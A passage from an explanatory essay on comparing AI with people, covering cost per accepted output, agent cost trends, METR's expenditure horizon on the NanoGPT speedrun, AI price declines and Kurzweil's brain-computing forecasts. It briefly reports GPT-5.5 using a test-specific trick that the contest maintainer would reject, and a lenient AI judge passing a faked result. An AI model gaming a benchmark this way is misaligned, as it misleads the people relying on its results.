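Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, disputed this in December 2025. They said the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of any of these, so people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. Both positions seem right, but about different conditions. With unlimited time and memory, Carlsen might learn to calculate like Stockfish,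 but in practice he has limited time in each game and a human lifespan in which to learn.

If we judge AI and people by their worst tasks, neither has surpassed the other. This result is coherent but not very useful. It was already true in 1997, when Deep Blue could play chess and nothing else, so we can't measure any of the progress since then this way.

### The case against comparing AI with individuals

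A third group rejects both verdicts because they compare AI with one person at a time. A February 2026 article in The Conversation, for example, argues that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. People think in inherited languages, learn from touch and movement before they can read, and build on methods developed by earlier generations. Scientists depend on colleagues and reviewers. The article therefore calls it a "category error" to ask whether a machine beats an individual.

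The Riemann proof is a good example for this side because it relied on Stepanov's method, on Alpöge's choice of approach, and on a library built by many volunteers. Counting the proof as a victory of AI over humanity credits Claude with work that many humans did.

But an individual mathematician would have used Stepanov's method and the library too, and we would still give her credit. Comparisons with individuals also answer practical questions. A patient who can see one doctor this afternoon wants to know whether the AI would do better than that doctor, and both can draw on what medicine has collectively achieved.

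Some of the article's other claims about AI are outdated. It describes systems that process information in isolation and do not cooperate, but by the end of 2026, agents had worked together on both the Fermat translation and Microsoft's diagnostic cases. The article's point about data is stronger. About 80% of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so a result for Chinese and English can't support a claim about translation in general.

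The objection is best understood as a demand for a stronger comparison group. Genewein and colleagues already define superintelligence against one, though nobody could assemble it. A smaller test could give a team of specialists and a team of AI agents the same unsolved problem and library, and the same few months to work. The MIT contest came closest, but the teams had only a few hours and the answers were already known.

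## What a correct output costs

If a specialist, a team and an AI system can all answer a client's question, the client will normally choose the cheapest. A model can draft a report for a few dollars that a consultant would charge hundreds for, but the client also pays for the drafts that fail and for someone to identify them. The figure to compare with the consultant's fee is therefore the cost per accepted output, which is total spending divided by the number of results good enough to use.

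### The arithmetic of a single task

The calculation needs four quantities:

- a, the cost of running the AI once
- v, the cost of checking what it produced
- p, the chance that the result passes the check
- h, the cost of having a person do the task

Suppose the client reruns the AI until a result passes, and the check never makes a mistake. Each attempt costs a + v, and a success takes 1/p attempts on average:

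> cost per accepted output = (a + v) / p

A more cautious client tries the AI once and gives the task to a person if it fails:

> cost per accepted output = a + v + (1 − p)h

This is cheaper than hiring the person from the start only if a + v is less than p × h, meaning that trying the AI costs less than the human work it is expected to save.

In a hypothetical example, a person charges $300 to write a report. An AI's attempt costs $9, checking it takes $75 of an expert's time, and half the attempts pass. If the client tries the AI once and pays the person when the attempt fails, the average cost is 9 + 75 + 0.5 × 300, or $234. The client saves 22%, although the AI's attempt costs only 3% of the person's fee. If fewer than 28% of attempts passed, using the AI first would cost more than hiring the person directly.

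Rerunning the AI until it succeeds would cost $168 on average. The break-even success rate is again 28%, so whenever trying the AI once lowers the average cost, retrying until it succeeds lowers it further. This assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of success, which METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 suggest is often false. If an AI always succeeds on half of a client's tasks and never on the rest, p is still 0.5, but retrying a failed task never helps. The client should then stop after one attempt, at an average cost of $234 per task.

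The saving depends much more on the check and the success rate than on the price of the AI:

| Change to the example, with one attempt | Average cost | Compared with the person |
|---|---|---|
| None | $234 | 22% cheaper |
| The AI's run costs $30 | $255 | 15% cheaper |
| The check costs $25 | $184 | 39% cheaper |
| 80% of attempts pass | $144 | 52% cheaper |
| The person charges only $100 | $134 | 34% dearer |

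Companies publish what their models cost to run, but rarely what it costs to check the results. Graders for GDPval, the test of office work, took over an hour to compare work that had taken a professional about seven hours. If graders and professionals earn the same, a rough estimate of the cost of checking is a seventh of h, or 14%, though judging one piece of work may be quicker than comparing two. Running the model adds 3%, so an agent would need to succeed about 17% of the time to break even. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index, with 15.8% of its freelance projects accepted, would fall just short. Animations and 3D models may take more or less time to check than office documents, so this shows only that such an agent could be very cheap to run and still not be worth using.

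Failed attempts matter less when a program can check the results automatically. Lean's proof checkers verified the Riemann proof in minutes at almost no cost, so a mathematician who wants only a valid proof can tolerate thousands of failures. A client who wants an engagement ring redrawn can't tolerate that many, because a person has to check each drawing.

### Costs that the formulas leave out

Real checks miss some mistakes. Suppose one in twenty of the AI's accepted reports contains a mistake that later costs the client $2,000. The AI writes half the reports, so this adds 0.5 × 0.05 × 2,000, or $50, to the average cost. The total rises to $284 and the saving shrinks to 5%. If the mistake costs $3,000, the AI route is more expensive than the person. A fair comparison would also include the cost of the person's undetected mistakes, which might be higher or lower.

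In software, such mistakes may matter more than wages. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates teams in which agents write features, fix bugs and test code while human developers supervise them. Bugs that reached customers were the main cost, ahead of the developers and the agents. Better agents saved money because they needed less supervision and let fewer bugs through, while poor ones did not save enough to cover their cost. These results depend on the price the simulation assigns to a bug, but they show why a cheaper check can cost more overall. For example, a client who relied on the Center for AI Safety's lenient AI judge would have spent less on checking but paid for a faked bathroom.

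Setting up an agent also costs money, since someone has to connect it to the client's files, write its instructions and test it. If setup costs $10,000, it adds $10 per report over 1,000 reports but $200 per report over 50, which is more than the $66 the AI saved on each one.

METR times people who are new to a project, and an employee who knows it might finish in, say, a third of the time. In the example, the employee's report would then cost $100 instead of $300, and the AI would have to succeed 84% of the time to break even, unless the employee could also check its work faster.

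A provider's list price may also be far from its own costs because of subsidies and strategic pricing, as Zhu (2026) warns in *The Price of Intelligence*, a study of what companies charge for AI. A client choosing between an AI and a consultant today can ignore this gap, but it matters for the broader claim that machines do the work with fewer resources than people. Testing that claim would mean counting the provider's losses and a share of the money spent on training the model, and arguably a share of the cost of the consultant's education too.

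### What a run costs in practice

Even the price of a single run is hard to predict. AI companies bill by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. At every step, an agent sends the growing record of its work back to the model, and the client pays for that text each time. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the number of tokens coding agents use varies widely between tasks and even between runs of the same task, and that runs using more tokens were no more likely to succeed. An agent that is stuck keeps using tokens. A client therefore needs to know the average cost over many runs, and one cheap demonstration is weak evidence of it.

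*AutoDataBench* (2026) correctly includes the cost of failures. It had five agents write tasks for training other language models, then divided each agent's total cost by the number of usable tasks. A usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, depending on the agent. The best agents weren't consistently the most expensive. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same quality score, 0.184 and 0.177, but one cost 2.3 times as much as the other per usable task.

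A session lasted 41 to 48 minutes, but Kimi K3 needed about four hours for each usable task, which implies roughly five sessions per success. Longer sessions didn't lower the cost per usable task, since it spent 3.4 times as much to produce about three times as many. A technical fault had a larger effect on cost. Providers usually charge less for text that a model has recently processed, but one agent, GLM-5.3, never received the discount. Its bill was $747, and the benchmark's designers estimate that it should have been about $168.

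### Whether AI gets dearer as tasks get longer

A longer task takes an agent more steps, which raises a, and gives it more chances to fail, which lowers p. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, works out what happens if an agent's success rate halves with every fixed increase in length, just as a radioactive sample decays. In the main example, an agent succeeds on half of five-hour tasks, takes 80 steps for each hour of human work and pays $0.22 a step, while a person earns $150 an hour. The agent retries until it succeeds:

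| Length of task | Agent succeeds | Cost with an agent | Cost with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87% | $43 | $150 |
| 8 hours | 33% | $597 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 11% | $3,286 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | $243,000 | $6,000 |

Stakenborg concludes that cheaper computing can't make up for the agent's failures on long tasks, because the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a price cut only divides the cost by a constant. Making the agent more reliable helps far more, and so does splitting the work. A 24-hour task costs 4.3 times as much with an agent as with a person, but only one to two times as much if it can be split into four to eight parts. Stakenborg revised the model a day later, after a comment from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose work it builds on.

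The $243,000 overstates what a client would spend, because nobody would pay for 256 attempts. A client who tried the agent once and then hired a person would spend about $7,000, which is 17% more than hiring the person alone. The $243,000 also depends on the assumption in Stakenborg's model that success falls exponentially as tasks get longer. METR's fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 is much flatter. With a curve of that shape, an agent would succeed on 22% of tasks eight times as long as its 50% horizon, instead of 0.4%, and would need between four and five attempts. METR has no tasks that long for a model with a 12-hour horizon, so nobody knows which shape is right there.

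Ord asked a simpler question, which was how much agents charge for an hour of human work and whether the rate is rising. In December 2025, Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, took the answer from a chart that METR had published with its results for GPT-5. For each model, the chart shows how the time horizon grows as the agent spends more. Dividing the spending by the horizon gives an hourly cost, which Ord reads off at two places on each curve:

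- The sweet spot is where the hourly cost is lowest.
- The saturation point is where extra spending has almost stopped helping, so that 10% more money lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

The human engineers on the chart cost $120 an hour. At their most cost-effective task lengths, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, but they cost far more near their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about $240 instead of $10. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour. Half of its attempts fail at that length, so the cost per success is $700 an hour, excluding the cost of checking the work.

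Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord takes this as moderate evidence that METR's trend is partly due to spending that can't keep growing. He expects affordable agents to fall further behind record-setting ones.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagree. They calculate that a frontier model costs about 3% of what a person would cost on tasks at the model's 50% horizon, and that this ratio has not risen as horizons have lengthened.

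These are the same ratio in different units. At Ord's human wage of $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60, which is within his range for sweet spots but about a hundredth of his figure for o3 at its longest horizon. Part of the gap can arise because each side measures at a different point on the curve. For example, an agent might reach a ten-hour horizon for $36 a task and a 12-hour horizon for $360. The same agent would then cost 3% as much as a person at ten hours and 25% as much at 12.

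Both sides can also agree that the total cost of a task has risen sharply. If one model does a one-hour task for $3.60 and its successor does a ten-hour task for $36, the cost has grown tenfold, but the client saves the same percentage. Ord accounts for this by dividing cost by task length, so the rise in total cost can't explain the disagreement about the trend.

Ord's evidence on the trend is the weaker of the two. It covers a handful of models, and he compares their costs with their horizons rather than their release dates. He also suspects that the prices for OpenAI's models, which supply most of his alarming figures, were estimates that should be several times lower. His warning still applies to records, because a developer who wants the highest score will keep spending well past the most cost-effective point. Epoch AI, replying to a related argument of Ord's, says these high costs may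 not last, because the cost of any given level of ability falls quickly once some model has reached it.

### METR's expenditure horizon

Ord and Redwood each have to choose a point at which to measure an agent's cost. METR (2026) instead proposes comparing the whole curves of progress against spending for agents and people. Its expenditure horizon is the budget up to which an agent makes more progress on a problem than a person would for the same money.

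METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on eight graphics chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, setting 82 records. The contest suits the measure because progress is steady, a computer can verify it, and some of the contest's inventions have spread to other AI projects.

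To estimate the cost of the human work, METR interviewed two of the most productive contributors about six of their records. Together, these took about 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from its code, then scaled the estimates up because they were too low for the six records whose hours were known. METR settled on 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounds to $2,500.

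The true figure could easily be higher. One contributor spent about 500 more hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24-hour average for the six records. METR also leaves out the volunteers' computing costs, which were only $3,000 or $4,000 per person over all their records.

Six models then worked alone on a version of the program from March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, on its own tokens and on experiments with 32 chips. METR reran their solutions many times to separate real improvements from luck, and found these expenditure horizons:

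- $0 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose apparent gains were all noise
- between $600 and $3,300 for the other four models, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 at the top

Opus 4.8 finished with a program about 1.5% faster. At METR's rate, a person would have achieved the same speedup for $3,750, and one of about 4% with the full $10,000. The agent was ahead for the first $3,300 of spending, then fell behind because it found few further speedups.

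Experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs, while one of the volunteers said that people had been limited by ideas rather than computing. METR thinks a cheaper harness would cut the agents' costs a lot, but would not dramatically change the horizons or help the agents find bigger improvements.

The result is very sensitive to the price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
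|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost moves Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. At the lowest human cost, GPT-5.5's horizon is slightly longer than Opus 4.8's. If the contributor's 500 hours should be counted, the real horizons are well above METR's headline figures.

The agents' results also need a downward correction, because the human records all count as accepted work, while the contest's maintainer would have rejected some of the agents' changes. In one, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the model once the model was very close to the target, a trick too closely fitted to this test. The maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He called one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way of loading data, the "coolest one", but described the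 agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

METR concludes that agents working alone had made little difference to the speedrun, since even $3,300 is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour behind all the records. The experiment doesn't measure how much people gain by working with an agent. It also leaves out the strongest models of 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that it doesn't cover Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which came out after the models METR tested.

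Newer models do much better on a similar test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model chooses experiments and learns from them in eight AI research tasks. The model describes each experiment to a separate agent, which writes the code. Human experts use the same agent, so neither side gains from being a better programmer. Jaffe and Sherburn paid 24 experts to read up on their subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

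Claude Opus 5.5 beat that baseline. It reached the same results with computing time lower by a factor of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. At the budgets tested, a client with these tasks would have no reason to switch to a person. METR anticipated this and notes that an expenditure horizon is well defined only while an agent's returns fall off faster than a person's, because otherwise the two curves may never cross.

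The eight tasks do favour machines, in that Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and automatic scoring, so v is close to zero. They also supplied the research question, whereas the agents whose papers were rejected had to work out for themselves what would count as a good answer to theirs.

### Cheap or impossible

Even if an agent outperforms a person for the first $1,000, running it twice for $2,000 doesn't double the gain. METR's explanation is that agents can achieve only the easier gains. The first agent achieves these quickly and cheaply, leaving none for the second. A person is slower but can also achieve harder gains.

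Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, claims more generally in *Expenditure on Agents* (2026) that an agent can usually either do a task for less than a person would charge or not do it at all. Ord's figure of $350 an hour for o3 would be an exception if it was right. Redwood's 3% figure fits the claim well.

In the formulas, p is then close to 1 for some tasks and close to 0 for others, and an average of 0.5 hides the difference. A client who could tell in advance which reports the AI can write would pay $84 for each of those and $300 for each of the others. With equal numbers of both, the average is $192, compared with $234 for a client who has to try the AI on everything. Knowing what the AI can do would therefore save $42 a report, more than four times the agent's fee.

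Cunningham also works out what this means for budgets. A company keeps spending on agents until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of value. At that point:

> spending / value = ε

Here ε is the elasticity, the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. If returns diminish quickly, ε is small and each dollar yields a lot on average. Suppose ε is 0.1 for agents and 0.5 for people. A company that spends $10 on agents and $90 on people gets $100 of value from the agents and $180 from the people. Agents take 10% of the budget but produce 36% of the value, so their share of spending understates their contribution.

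This calculation adds the two kinds of value together as if neither depended on the other. But Demirer and colleagues found that much more code on GitHub led to few extra releases, because people still had to review it. In a company where review limits releases in this way, we can't credit the agents with a fixed share of the value, because their code is worth little until a person has approved it.

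### Why three prices of AI move differently

Reports that AI is getting cheaper may refer to the price of a token, the price of a fixed test score or the price of a finished task. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report from Epoch AI, measure the price of a score. Zhu measures prices per token and tries to measure them per task. Their results look contradictory at first:

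| What the buyer pays for | Change in price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A token from the same model | Falls 7% a year | Zhu |
| A token from a model of constant ability | Falls about 40% a year | Zhu |
| A fixed score on a benchmark | Falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year | Gundlach and colleagues |
| A fixed score on a benchmark | Falls by a factor of 13 a year | Roodman |
| Running the newest models on a benchmark | Rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year | Gundlach and colleagues |
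| A completed task | No clear change | Zhu |

Providers seldom cut the token price of an existing model. Buyers get more for their money when a company launches a better model at about the price of the old one. To account for this, Zhu uses list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 to estimate how the price of a token changed for a fixed level of ability. The estimated fall of 40% is rough, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%, and all of it came in 2025.

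The price of a fixed score falls much faster, partly because it tracks the cheapest way to get that score. A new model may need only a fraction of the tokens, and its cost counts immediately, even if most customers don't switch to it at once. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of GPQA Diamond, the test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, o3 scored 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the drop at 725-fold. That is at least 80-fold a year, which is far from typical even of Roodman's own results.

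The fall in price also slowed. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* reports that the price on Roodman's five benchmarks fell by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, the first rate would cut the price 75-fold and the second less than fivefold. On some of the tests, the price stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that Roodman's data begin in 2023 and that the earlier part of his comparison with other technologies is extrapolated.

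Better chips explain only a little of this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues into a factor of about 1.3 a year from hardware and about 3 a year from better algorithms. The algorithm figure was measured on models that anyone can download. Together the two make a factor of about 4 a year, and competition between providers may account for some of the rest.

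Meanwhile, the newest models are getting more expensive to use because they are larger and reason at greater length. Both trends can hold at once, just as last year's laptop gets cheaper while the top model gets more expensive. Buyers who always want the best model will pay more over time.

Researchers know least about the price of a finished task, which is the price that matters for comparing AI with people. Zhu reported a result for it in the first version of his or her paper but withdrew it in the November 2026 version as not established. Zhu had only one count of the tokens each model uses per task, taken in the summer of 2026, and had to assume it applied to every earlier month. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's study, so they can't confirm or refute Roodman's 13-fold fall.

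The example of the $300 report shows that the prices of a token, a run and a finished report can move in different directions. Suppose a new model costs half as much per token but uses ten times as many tokens. The price of a run then rises fivefold, from $9 to $45. If the extra reasoning raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, the average report costs 45 + 75 + 0.2 × 300, or $180, which is 23% less than the previous $234.

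Suppose instead that the old model becomes 13 times cheaper, as Roodman's average would imply after a year. The run costs 69 cents instead of $9, but the client still pays $75 for the check and $300 for every second report. The average cost falls from $234 to about $226, a drop of less than 4%.

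## Kurzweil's date for brain-level computing at $1,000

The best-known forecast of the price of machine intelligence is by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who now works on AI at Google. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain "around the year 2023".

Kurzweil measures computing power in calculations per second and credits the brain with 20 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁶). His forecast is therefore about matching the brain's computing power, not its ability. The essay calls such hardware "necessary but not sufficient" because the machine also needs the right software. Kurzweil expects a computer that can pass for a person in conversation later, in 2029.

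### Several dates for the same machine

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, gives the date as 2019, but people quote the price as either $1,000 or $4,000. indi.ca's *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong* has "a $1,000 computing device (in 1999 dollars)", and a review from the time, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, gives the same price more loosely. Other critics quote $4,000. Both prices are probably Kurzweil's own, since the book has a chapter on 2019 and a separate time line, which a review on the website Fourmilab describes. The difference matters little, because a factor of four is only two doublings, or about two years at the rate he expected.

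The 2001 essay also gives two dates. It lists 2023 as the year $1,000 of computing will match the brain, but a little further on it predicts that personal computers will do so "by around 2020". A later timeline of his predictions in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, also gives 2020, but for 10¹⁶ cps, half the essay's figure for the brain. I'll use 2023 because it is the most generous of these dates and the one the essay supports with a formula.

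### How he got 2023

The brain's side of the calculation is a single multiplication:

> 10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ cps

For the machines, Kurzweil plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years at first, then every two, and was doubling every year by the time he wrote. He fitted a curve to the data:

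> cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900, the power of 3.4 is 1 and the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so $1,000 buys one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000, the exponent is 9.4, which gives 2.5 billion cps. For 2023, it is 16.03, which gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶ cps, about half the brain's figure. The result for 2024 is 2.3 × 10¹⁶ cps, and the curve crosses the brain's figure in late 2023. The curve also reproduces his date of 2037 for a brain's worth of computing at one cent.

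The essay explains the growth by feedback. Better computers help engineers design better computers, so computing power grows at a rate proportional to its current level, which gives a constant doubling time. To make the doubling time shrink, Kurzweil adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially. He then makes an algebra error. His final expression simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², which grows more slowly than the "double exponential" he claims. Solving his equations correctly does give a double exponential, the shape of his fitted curve, so the error is harmless. But the forecast depends on more spending continuing to speed up progress.

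### What $1,000 bought in 2023 and 2026

Kurzweil's curve is in constant dollars, so $1,000 in 2001 equals about $1,700 in 2023 and roughly $1,900 in late 2026. A graphics card, a part designed for video games that also runs AI models, gives a consumer the most computing for that money. The table uses Nvidia's list prices and published peak speeds for two of its top consumer cards. "Full precision" means arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. "Low precision" means arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values but are often good enough for running AI models.

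| | 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Card | RTX 4090 (launched 2022) | RTX 5090 (launched 2025) |
| List price | $1,599 | $1,999 |
| Speed at full precision | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 1.05 × 10¹⁴ |
| Shortfall from 2 × 10¹⁶ | 240-fold | 190-fold |
| Speed at low precision | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Shortfall from 2 × 10¹⁶ | 15-fold | 12-fold |

The prediction failed in 2023 at either precision, and it still hasn't come true. Low precision is the fairer test, because Kurzweil assumes that machines after 2000 will do the simple calculations of neural networks, which he takes to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. Nvidia advertises twice the low-precision speeds shown here because it counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Counting them would cut the shortfalls to about eightfold and sixfold. The shortfalls would grow if the price included a computer to put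 the card in, or if it reflected what shops have charged, which has often been well above the list price.

The curve continues to rise after 2023 and reaches 2 × 10¹⁷ cps in late 2026, ten times the figure for one brain. The newer card's low-precision speed matches the curve's value for mid-2020.

Some of Kurzweil's earlier hardware forecasts did better. In the 1999 book, he expected a $1,000 personal computer to manage about a trillion calculations per second by 2009. AMD's Radeon HD 5870, a $379 graphics card released in September 2009, had a published peak of 2.7 trillion. Ordinary processors that year were much slower, though, and in 2011 Fourmilab's reviewer thought the book's picture of 2009 far too optimistic. In the essay, Kurzweil also expected supercomputers to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010, and IBM's Sequoia did so in 2012.

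### Growth continued but did not speed up

Kurzweil's later figures show that computing power per dollar grew more slowly after 2005 than his 2001 formula predicted. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. He took this as a sign that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". But his 2001 formula gives a rise of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, about 20 times the increase he reported.

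An 11,200-fold rise in 18 years is a doubling every 16 months, the same rate the book gives. According to the curve, the doubling time should have shrunk to 11 months by 2023.

He was still expecting faster growth in 2009. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computing per dollar had risen a billionfold since he was a student, and that "we'll do it again in the next 25 years". A billionfold rise is about 30 doublings. Since he started at MIT in 1965, his figure implies a doubling roughly every 17 or 18 months up to 2009. His forecast required one every ten months. At 16 months per doubling, computing per dollar would rise about 440,000-fold in 25 years, less than one two-thousandth of the rise he forecast.

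The two graphics cards suggest that consumers have recently done even worse. The newer card is 27% faster, but its list price is 25% higher, so it offers almost the same speed per dollar as the older one. Two cards are a small sample, and demand from AI companies may have pushed up the price of the newer one.

### How much computing a brain does

*Brain limits* estimates the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶, close to the 2 × 10¹⁶ assumed so far. It multiplies 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, by about ten impulses per second.

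The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because two differences in the assumptions nearly cancel out. *Brain limits* assumes ten times as many connections as Kurzweil does, each working at a twentieth of the speed. Kurzweil's number of connections with the slower speed would give 10¹⁵, and the larger number of connections with his speed would give 2 × 10¹⁷. The two sources therefore support any estimate within a 200-fold range.

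Kurzweil's essay also contains an argument for a much lower figure. It describes Lloyd Watts's computer model of part of the human hearing system and reports that efficient simulations of this kind need about a thousandth of the computation the neurons could theoretically perform. If that were true of the whole brain, 2 × 10¹³ cps would be enough, and the 2023 card is four times as fast as that even at full precision. By 2024 Kurzweil had lowered his own estimate to about 10¹⁴.

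The most careful survey of the question is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and asked how much computing would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. His main methods were:

- working out how detailed a model of the neurons and synapses has to be, and what it would cost to run
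- taking a part of the brain's work that machines can already imitate, such as the processing in the retina, and scaling up
- using the brain's energy supply to set a ceiling, since physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a unit of information

He gives most weight to the first, which gives a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He also stresses that neuroscientists have not reached a consensus.

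The next table compares these estimates with the RTX 5090:

| Estimate of the brain | cps | At full precision | At low precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, bottom of range | 10¹³ | 10 times enough | 170 times enough |
| Kurzweil in 2024 | 10¹⁴ | Just enough | 17 times enough |
| Carlsmith, probably sufficient | 10¹⁵ | 10-fold short | 1.7 times enough |
| *Brain limits* | 10¹⁶ | 95-fold short | 6-fold short |
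| Kurzweil in 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 190-fold short | 12-fold short |
| Carlsmith, top of range | 10¹⁷ | 950-fold short | 60-fold short |

The same card can have 170 times a brain's computing power or about a thousandth of it, depending on which estimate of the brain's computing power is used. A forecast should be judged against the target it was made with, and Kurzweil's missed that target, although it would have succeeded under his 2024 estimate.

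### What counts as a calculation

On a chip, a calculation is usually one addition or multiplication. A synapse passes on a chemical signal and may get stronger or weaker as it does so, and nobody has established how many additions and multiplications are equivalent to that. If each signal needs one multiplication and one addition, Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ becomes 4 × 10¹⁶ and the card's shortfall doubles. If a realistic model of the chemistry needs 100 operations per signal, the shortfall grows 100-fold. But the requirement falls if the computer can skip connections that carry no signal, because few connections would be signalling 200 times a second.

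Carlsmith avoids this problem by asking how much computing power would be enough to do the brain's tasks, without claiming that any number of chip operations is the brain's true equivalent. He points out that this doesn't give the minimum either, since the most efficient way to do a task may be very different from the brain's. A chess program on a laptop beats the world champion with a small fraction of 2 × 10¹⁶ cps, so brain-level hardware is neither necessary nor sufficient for beating humans at a single task.

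A computer also needs enough memory and a fast enough way to read it, and the RTX 5090 falls much further short on both than its 12-fold shortfall in calculating speed. Storing the strength of each of Kurzweil's 10¹⁴ connections as a 4-bit number would take 50 terabytes, about 1,600 times the card's memory. Using every stored number 200 times a second would mean reading 10¹⁶ bytes per second, and the card can read about 1.8 × 10¹². Programmers can sometimes make up for a lack of memory by calculating more. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its connections, so the program recalculated the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

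Training also takes extra computation. One of Carlsmith's examples is an image-recognition program that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took a billion times as many to train. A $1,000 machine that could run a brain-sized program might be far too slow to train it.

### Whether a hundredfold error costs only six years

Kurzweil anticipated the objection that his figure for the brain's computing power might be badly wrong. He argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move the date by only "a relatively small number of years". He didn't say how many, but in discussing how much cheaper neural-network calculations are, he equated a factor of 100 with about six years. We can apply the same conversion to errors in his figure for the brain.

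A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings. At the curve's 11 months per doubling, that takes six years, so the reply works if the curve is right. It works less well at slower rates of growth, such as Kurzweil's own 16 months or the 1.3-fold yearly improvement in hardware that came up in the discussion of AI prices:

| Growth in computing per dollar | Delay from a 100-fold error | Delay from a 10,000-fold error |
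|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2001 curve | 6 years | 11 years |
| Doubling every 16 months | 9 years | 18 years |
| 1.3-fold a year | 18 years | 35 years |

The last column matters because Carlsmith's plausible range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, spans a factor of 10,000. Kurzweil is right that exponential growth turns large errors into modest delays. But in his reply he takes the growth rate for granted, and a slower rate delays the original date and makes every error about the brain shift it by more years.

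If computing per dollar doubles every 16 months from the RTX 5090's low-precision level, $1,000 in 2001 dollars would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ cps in about 2031. If it improves by 30% a year, the date is about 2036. At full precision, the dates are about 2037 and 2046. Kurzweil's 2024 estimate for the brain is only 10¹⁴ cps. Consumers could buy that much computing in 2018, when Nvidia launched the RTX 2080 Ti, which reaches that speed with 16-bit numbers. By that estimate, his date of 2023 was five years too late rather than at least eight years too early.

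## Kurzweil's predictions about what machines would be able to do

Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, so that prediction can't have failed yet. His 2023 date was for the price of hardware, and anyone who faults him for promising human-level AI by the early 2020s has confused the two predictions.

La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reports that in 1999 Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test within 30 years. The test checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Kurzweil has long kept to the 2029 date, but he now thinks it may be too cautious.

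### What he predicted, and for when

These are his main dated statements about ability:

| Published | Prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Neural networks and genetic algorithms take up most of the work computers do | 2019 |
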